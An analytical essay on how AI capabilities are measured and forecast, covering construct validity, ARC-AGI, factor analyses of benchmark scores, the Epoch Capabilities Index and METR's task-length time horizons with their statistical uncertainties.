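Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test of "reasoning" has poor construct validity if people can pass it by remembering similar questions. Such problems are common in AI, as Bean and colleagues (2025) documented in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which Reynolds cites. Combining many benchmarks into one score won't necessarily fix this. Averaging reduces independent errors, but if most of the tests reward the same shortcut, so will the combined score. Correlations among the scores aren't enough to show that the tests measure the intended ability, since a shared shortcut could also produce them.

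In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that people commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they infer intelligence from a test score. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but a system that passes isn't necessarily generally intelligent, because a method that works only on that test would also pass. Better tests would still leave this inference in place.

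Roitblat's example is the mutilated checkerboard. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a 64-square board. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. Someone else might notice that every domino covers one black and one red square, while the two missing corners have the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both get the right answer, but on a much larger board the first solver would have to begin an enormous new search, while the second would already know the answer. Anyone who saw only their answers for the original board couldn't tell which solver would cope with the larger one.

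Mitchell's doubts about giving machines exams written for people are an example of this problem. Roitblat cites the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice raises a student's score by 115 points on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Roitblat also notes that a language model's training data contains far more practice material than a student could memorize in that time.

The charge of fallacy isn't enough to make Roitblat's case, though, because hardly any scientific inference is deductively valid. A passed test is still evidence to the extent that the alternative methods would probably have failed it. The larger board is a good test because exhaustive search does badly on it. The argument supports designing tests that shortcuts would fail, which is roughly what François Chollet set out to do.

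### Measuring how a system learns

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. They can make a system excellent at chess this way without making it any better at learning something else. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To measure that, a tester has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

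The ARC-AGI tests put this idea into practice. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles helps little. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with interactive environments.

By late 2026 leading models had gone a long way toward solving that version as well. Astra got its standard score and its near-perfect score on the same tasks, and the only difference was that the software preserved its reasoning between requests when it scored near-perfectly. This suggests that much of the standard shortfall came from losing track of earlier work rather than failing to understand new environments. The higher score is therefore the better basis for projecting performance in software that keeps the model's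 reasoning, and the lower score in software that discards it.

The result counts against one part of the restricted hypothesis, since it shows that models can succeed in an unfamiliar format, at least within this style of puzzle. But every environment has a definite goal, and a program can tell whether the player has reached it. ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not test the other part of the hypothesis, that models do well only where success is easy to check.

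### From proofs to judgement

The mathematics of 2026 is similarly mixed evidence, on a larger scale. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Claude couldn't have memorized the proof, because nobody had one, and trying examples couldn't have been enough, because the hypothesis concerns infinitely many numbers. The proof is strong evidence against Roitblat's 2025 claim that models could report insights people had already published but couldn't solve insight problems to which nobody knew the answer. It also makes it hard to argue that models merely do well on exam questions.

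AI's results in mathematics are weaker evidence about work in other fields. The Riemann hypothesis is an exact statement that people had already singled out as important, and proof-checking software can accept or reject a formal proof of it. A model can therefore try thousands of ideas, most of them bad, and succeed if one works. A laboratory director choosing next year's research programme can't run thousands of programmes and keep the best. The mathematical results also don't directly measure what a publicly available model does alone, because the Riemann proof was a joint effort by a mathematician and a model, and the Navier–Stokes work was done by an internal OpenAI model.

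METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how well AI performance carries over to tasks that require judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) limited its main conclusion accordingly, calling Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this conclusion mainly on a contest in AI engineering and on information from Anthropic.

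METR's larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that models could complete in the main test suite kept growing exponentially.

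Models also improved at the evaluation-design task. METR graded the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These grades are consistent with METR finding no useful design, if a design can reach the bar without being one that METR would want to run. Counting usable designs can miss this kind of improvement, because a model could go from hopeless to nearly good enough while its count stayed at zero. The significance of the zero also depends on how many first drafts by human researchers the same staff would accept.

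METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update contains few judgement tasks. Two grades a year apart on one kind of task are weak evidence for predicting when models will design evaluations as well as METR's staff do. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, and thought much more work was needed.

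Research on AI safety provides a second measurement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for safety research, had them discuss their disagreements, and kept only the ratings they gave with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers judged one better. Human researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's figure by about ten percentage points either way, so the result barely distinguishes Fable 5 from guessing. The test also excludes comparisons on which the researchers could not agree, and research managers have to make those too.

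### Whether skill at checkable tasks spreads

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says he thinks critics who cite such results confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it. He accepts that models are weaker on tasks that are hard to check, but estimates that they are only a couple of years behind on those tasks. If he is right, the restricted hypothesis is wrong about the future even if it describes the present fairly well.

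The best evidence for this concerns philosophical reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has assembled LMCA, a dataset of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the researchers compare their scores. METR (2026) used LMCA in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. According to Todd, models have improved steadily on it for three years, and at the pace since 2023 they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. This agrees with METR's finding that models still fall short at scoring arguments. But matching experts at scoring arguments isn't the same as matching them at thinking of good ones, so even here there is another step from a tested task to an untested one.

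Todd also cites a benchmark of "research taste", in which models design experiments to improve an outcome such as a model's performance after further training. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less computing power. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026, but it measures only an aspect of judgement that has a checkable result. Evidence from legal work is less clear-cut but perhaps closer to what employers want. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks made by the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. That is far from replacing a lawyer, but the restricted hypothesis in its strict form gave little reason to expect the rise.

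These trends make it hard to argue that judgement isn't improving. They are weaker evidence for Todd's further claim that AI generalizes from more verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones, because they could have other causes. Larger or better pre-training could improve both kinds of skill, and developers can also train models directly on judgement tasks. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that the standard training methods still work on less verifiable tasks, only more slowly. If models are improving that way, their gains in judgement may owe little to skills learned from mathematics.

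The poor results also don't show that skills fail to transfer. Mythos 5's bad choices on an open-ended task and Fable 5's 60% on research proposals show only how well the models performed at one time, and both might have done even worse without their training in mathematics and code. A direct test would take two copies of a model, give one extra reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only, and compare them on judgement tasks that neither had practised.

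The answer would affect forecasts of human-level AI. If skill spreads from checkable tasks to others, rapid progress in mathematics is a reason to expect faster progress in choosing research directions or advising clients. If judgement improves mainly through direct training, its progress will depend on how quickly developers can obtain reliable opinions from experts, and an AI proof of another famous theorem would be little reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

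## Whether test scores reflect one general ability

Using benchmark scores to predict performance on untested tasks would be easier to justify if all the scores reflected a single ability. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human test results reflect such an ability, and AI researchers have recently adopted their statistical methods.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. He attributed this to a general intelligence, *g*, that contributes to every test. Factor analysis is a method for finding how many underlying dimensions, called factors, are needed to reproduce the correlations in a set of scores.

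The simplest version has one factor. Let $z_{ij}$ be the score of AI model $i$ on test $j$, rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. Then

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}, \qquad r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k .$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's position on the factor, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as luck or a skill that only this test requires. If these remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation $r_{jk}$ between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The researcher looks for loadings that reproduce the table of correlations, and adds a second factor if the first leaves too much unexplained. In parallel analysis, a common way to choose the number of factors, the researcher keeps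 only those larger than random data of the same size would produce.

Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores capturing the most variation among the models. If $K$ tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K} .$$

The first principal component of twelve unrelated tests would account for 8% of their variance, compared with 75% if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.73. Some studies report a share of all the variance and others a share of only the variance that the tests have in common, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

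### The evidence for a general factor

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes one of the largest studies, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024). They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had hoped to group the tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as on-the-spot reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of that kind fitted the data acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They thought the general factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence, because the tests mostly measured acquired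 knowledge.

More recent models show a similar pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Of its 548 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and parallel analysis kept a single factor. A lone factor carries all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. It carried 74.5% of the common variance.

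The correlations extend across subjects. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on others almost as well across subjects as within a subject. Kearns points out that this makes it hard to measure a specific ability. If a mathematics benchmark correlates with a geography benchmark as strongly as with other mathematics benchmarks, the scores give no reason to think that mathematical ability is separate from general benchmark performance.

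### From correlated benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's researchers used this agreement to compare models that had never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

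The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0, a new one has unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. An early model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0. A later model scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. If the latest model scores 88% on the new benchmark, its capability is 4. The early and latest models can be compared even though they were never tested on the same benchmark, because the model between them was tested on both.

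Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains only differences in capability, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. They used an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to set both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same curve, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates a range of plausible values for every other model. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the informative range.

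A ten-point gain on the index can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, at about 145, but ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply around that point. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that an ECI value means nothing by itself and is useful only for comparing models. The scale's two reference points are both AI systems, so no particular value corresponds to human level.

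The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false and made the assumption for simplicity, but the formula works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the errors formed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A model built for one field may get a low ECI even if it excels in that field.

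### How a shared trend imitates a shared ability

Test scores can correlate strongly even when the skills behind them are unrelated. Suppose developers release four models a year for five years and test each on translation and chess. They improve the two skills through separate efforts, and among models released in the same year, translation scores don't predict chess scores. Across all twenty models, the scores can still correlate strongly because later models tend to be better at both.

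| Year | Good at both | Good at translation | Good at chess | Weak at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 15 | 15, 5 | 5, 15 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 35, 35 | 35, 25 | 25, 35 | 25, 25 |
| 3 | 55, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 45, 45 |
| 4 | 75, 75 | 75, 65 | 65, 75 | 65, 65 |
| 5 | 95, 95 | 95, 85 | 85, 95 | 85, 85 |

In each row the correlation is exactly zero. Across all twenty models, the yearly rise contributes a variance of 800 to each skill and the differences within a year contribute 25, so

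$$r = \frac{800}{800 + 25} \approx 0.97 ,$$

and the first component captures 98% of the variance. Someone who saw only the pooled scores would find an almost perfect general factor. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

One way to correct for release date is to subtract from each score the value that the model's release date predicts, then repeat the analysis. In the example, this would remove the correlation. When Zhu did it, the first factor's share of common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of 15 points would indicate a substantial date effect. The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, and the fall was 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Parallel analysis still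 kept one factor after the adjustment, so correcting for release date did not remove the correlation among Zhu's benchmarks as it does for translation and chess in the table.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same kind of check on 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Removing the date trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Among models of similar age, those that score higher on one of these tests tend to score higher on the others.

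Kearns adjusted for size instead of date, using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and correlated with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Subtracting the scores predicted from size lowered the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size, and shows that it splits when a statistical model includes size. But it also split, into factors with 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance, when Kearns left size out and only transformed the scores to allow for their flattening near the top and bottom of the scale. Adding size to that analysis hardly changed the result.

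Adjusting test scores for model size or date cannot settle whether there is a general ability. If larger or newer models are better at everything because they have more of a single ability, the adjustment removes part of that ability's effect along with any coincidental trend. The remaining correlations could also arise because a rich company can afford to improve all of its model's skills separately.

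### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

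AI's history contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text, outdid specialized programs at one language task after another. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in its benchmark data. The first component captured about half of the variance in scores, with positive weights on all the benchmarks. A second component, only borderline significant, separated models that were good at operating software from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the software end were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that skill hadn't carried over evenly to other tasks.

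Progress can be broad whether or not test scores reflect one general ability. If they don't, broad progress lasts only as long as developers keep paying for data and training in each field. As Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." A forecaster would then have to ask which fields are worth a developer's money.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already begun to weaken. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Krakauer calls the second figure provisional, and it is very weak evidence, because four unrelated benchmarks scored on only four models would typically produce a first component of around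 60% by chance. A comparison on five benchmarks is firmer, though its samples are still very small. The share fell from 92% to 77% between two earlier groups of seven models. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies adopting different designs. Saturated benchmarks could also contribute, because the remaining differences between models on them are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

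Krakauer also reports that after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with a mean of −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. Most of this pattern is a mathematical consequence of the removal. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so the remainders of each model's scores add up to roughly zero, and the mean correlation among five such remainders has to be about −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated after the removal (+0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (+0.53), which suggests narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor.

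### Whether one index predicts work-like tasks

Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's snapshot stand in for paid work, with professional assignments and multi-step tasks that use software tools. If paid work required a distinct ability, these four might form their own factor, but they didn't under the rule Zhu set beforehand.

Zhu then hid each of the four paid-work benchmarks in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors, re-estimated each time without the hidden benchmark, accounted for 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, as the mean squared error on the standardized scores fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision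 trees. With linear methods, three factors also did better on the eight academic benchmarks, so the gain doesn't show that paid work requires a separate ability.

This is decent support for extending a general score to a new benchmark of a familiar kind. It would be stronger if the eleven predictors had excluded the other three work-like benchmarks. Part of the predictive success also comes from the shared trend, since release date and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variation. The prediction was also of a benchmark score, not the quality of anyone's work.

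### Agreement on rank without agreement on distance

A forecast needs a capability scale that gets the distances between models right, as well as their order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three models in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 30, but extending the two trends gives very different dates for reaching a given level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper estimates how fast AI is getting cheaper at a constant level of capability, using a capability scale that Zhu built from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Zhu then audited the four inferences that lead from the scores to the price index.

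| Inference | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Do the scores reflect the capability they are meant to measure? | Failed |
| Generalization | Does performance extend beyond these benchmarks? | Not established |
| Extrapolation | Does the scale track capability outside the tests? | Passed |
| Decision | Is the scale precise enough for a price index? | Passed, with an unexpected pattern |

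The scoring inference failed because of problems with the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of these ten benchmarks, and six worked differently for models released in different years, even after allowing for scores near the ceiling. That would happen if newer models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways. The data were too sparse to establish the generalization inference, which is the closest to the step from tested to untested tasks.

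The extrapolation result is weak support. The scale rises with release date and agrees with users' preferences between models and with the ECI, but Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure would too. When Zhu compared the scale with answers to individual questions, they agreed well on three of five benchmarks but hardly at all on chess puzzles. For the decision inference, the scale was most precise for the best models, because companies and leaderboards test them most. Zhu had expected it to be least precise for them because they saturate benchmarks.

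Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998). But it lowered the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. With the method specified in advance, the estimate went from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance. The ECI is a different scale, and nobody has shown that its spacing is wrong. Still, the agreement among benchmarks that makes the ECI's ranking believable doesn't guarantee that ten points mean the same amount of progress in 2024 and in 2026. Forecasts that extend the ECI's rise over time depend on that consistency.

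### Jagged profiles under a strong general factor

AI researchers call the abilities of current models *jagged*, meaning far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. A model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but fell short on office work would have a jagged profile. Jaggedness does not contradict the evidence for a general factor, because that evidence comes from correlations across models, while jaggedness describes how one model's abilities compare with a person's.

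Three successive models could score 120, 160 and 200 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in planning a project, where 100 is human level on each task. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation in them. Yet the newest model scores twice the human level in mathematics and less than half of it in planning. Factor analysis can't detect this difference because it first rescales every test to an average of 0, which removes the comparison with people. If both trends continued, planning would reach human level six models after the newest one, although mathematics had already passed it by the first. A single general ability would therefore not be enough to date AGI on definitions that require human level at every task, because the date would depend on the last task to reach it.

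Factor analysis can't reveal some of the deepest gaps in models' abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for instance, both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A test on which every model scores zero has no variation, so it can't be correlated with other tests and researchers have to leave it out. The general factor therefore summarizes only abilities on which models differ.

### The comparison with human intelligence

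In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer, which is less than in most of the AI studies. This difference does not show that AI models have more general intelligence than people. A sample of models from 2023 to 2026 is like a sample of children aged four to sixteen, whose vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly because both improve with age. Unlike people, models are also designed to do well on the tests. AI companies train them on overlapping data, copy one another's methods and know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

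Psychologists take human *g* seriously largely because of evidence from outside any single set of tests. Krakauer cites findings that estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, health and performance at work. There is some evidence that AI's general factor is also consistent across tests, since Zhu's scale and the ECI rank models similarly, though they share much of their data. There is little evidence that it predicts outcomes outside the tests. The evidence that human *g* predicts job performance doesn't show that AI's general factor does too, because researchers extracted that factor from a different population.

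Even in people, the correlations don't prove that *g* is a cause. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that produces it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern could arise without the capacity. If the mind has thousands of small, independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 73% of them, any two tests will share many abilities. Their scores will correlate at about 0.73, the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found in AI models.

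Thomson's account would still justify some predictions about untested tasks. A model that did well on existing benchmarks would probably do well on any new task that drew on the same pool of small abilities, even if it had no general ability. The prediction would fail for a job that depended heavily on something outside the pool, such as remembering for months what a particular client wants.

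## Measuring AI by the length of tasks and extending the trend

To extend a trend several years ahead, a forecaster needs a scale that has no ceiling and compares AI with people. Single benchmarks saturate too soon, and no value of the ECI corresponds to human level. METR's *time horizon* measures ability by how long people take to do the tasks AI can complete, so forecasters can ask when AI will handle tasks that take people a day, a month or a year.

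A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long an AI can work unattended, a common misreading, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From a set of tasks to a horizon

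METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, the longest of which would take a person about 30 hours. Each task has full instructions and a program that scores the result. A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

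METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.

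For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ is the system's chance of success, the curve is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

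$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad h_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} .$$

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$. The curve predicts 67% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If the curve were flatter, with $\beta = 0.7$ and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 17 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's curve to mathematical puzzles and compares the curve with a simpler rule in which success decays exponentially with task length, as it would if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. Under that rule, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, whereas under METR's curve the ratio depends on $\beta$, which is estimated from the data.

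A model that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR looked at results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of around two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were which could rely on GPT-5 for the first group and avoid wasting time retrying the second.

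To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 h = a + bD, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{1}{b} .$$

If the best horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, it has doubled three times, once every four months. The method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it doesn't force the growth to be exponential.

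### From two seconds to a working week

METR's 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of that paper, traces the rise from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. If the trend in METR's paper continues, AI would succeed at half of month-long software tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031.

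In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates after expanding the task set from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend was steeper, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024.

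The best models would soon be too capable for even the larger set of tasks to measure well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew the forecast less than two months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a system fails at so few tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

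The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
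| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | | Faisal |

The figures are reasonably consistent. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon doubled about 3.5 times, or once every 3.7 months. The November doubling time is not evidence of further acceleration, because it falls within January's interval for the trend since 2023 and is longer than the estimate for the trend since 2024.

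Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to use the trend to predict even a year ahead. In January, Cotra gave a range of 15 to 40 hours, and a week-long horizon is at the top of that range. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That is well above the figure for Astra, though METR may yet measure longer horizons for newer models.

### How far to trust the hours

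METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the current pace. It is wide partly because there are few tasks of any given length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only about six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training it for such contests. METR's January revision partly addressed this criticism by adding tasks. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

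The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and used estimates for the rest. METR also thinks its measured times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to the material, unlike professionals who do equivalent work every day. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If only the fastest half of the participants finish a task, their average understates how long it would take a typical person.

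In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, partly because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor $c$ changes every horizon from $h$ to $ch$. Since $\log ch = \log c + \log h$, the trend line shifts up or down without changing its slope.

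An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler worries that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR would then have underestimated recent models' horizons relative to older models', and true growth would be faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

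The choice of tasks also matters more than the human times did in this reanalysis. Changing the task set in January cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models. METR attributes the change to older models' horizons falling and newer ones' rising, and thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The finding that the trend is robust therefore covers only errors in timing people, on roughly the kind of task METR uses.

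### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve $f$ whose shape the data determine, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer:

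$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t) .$$

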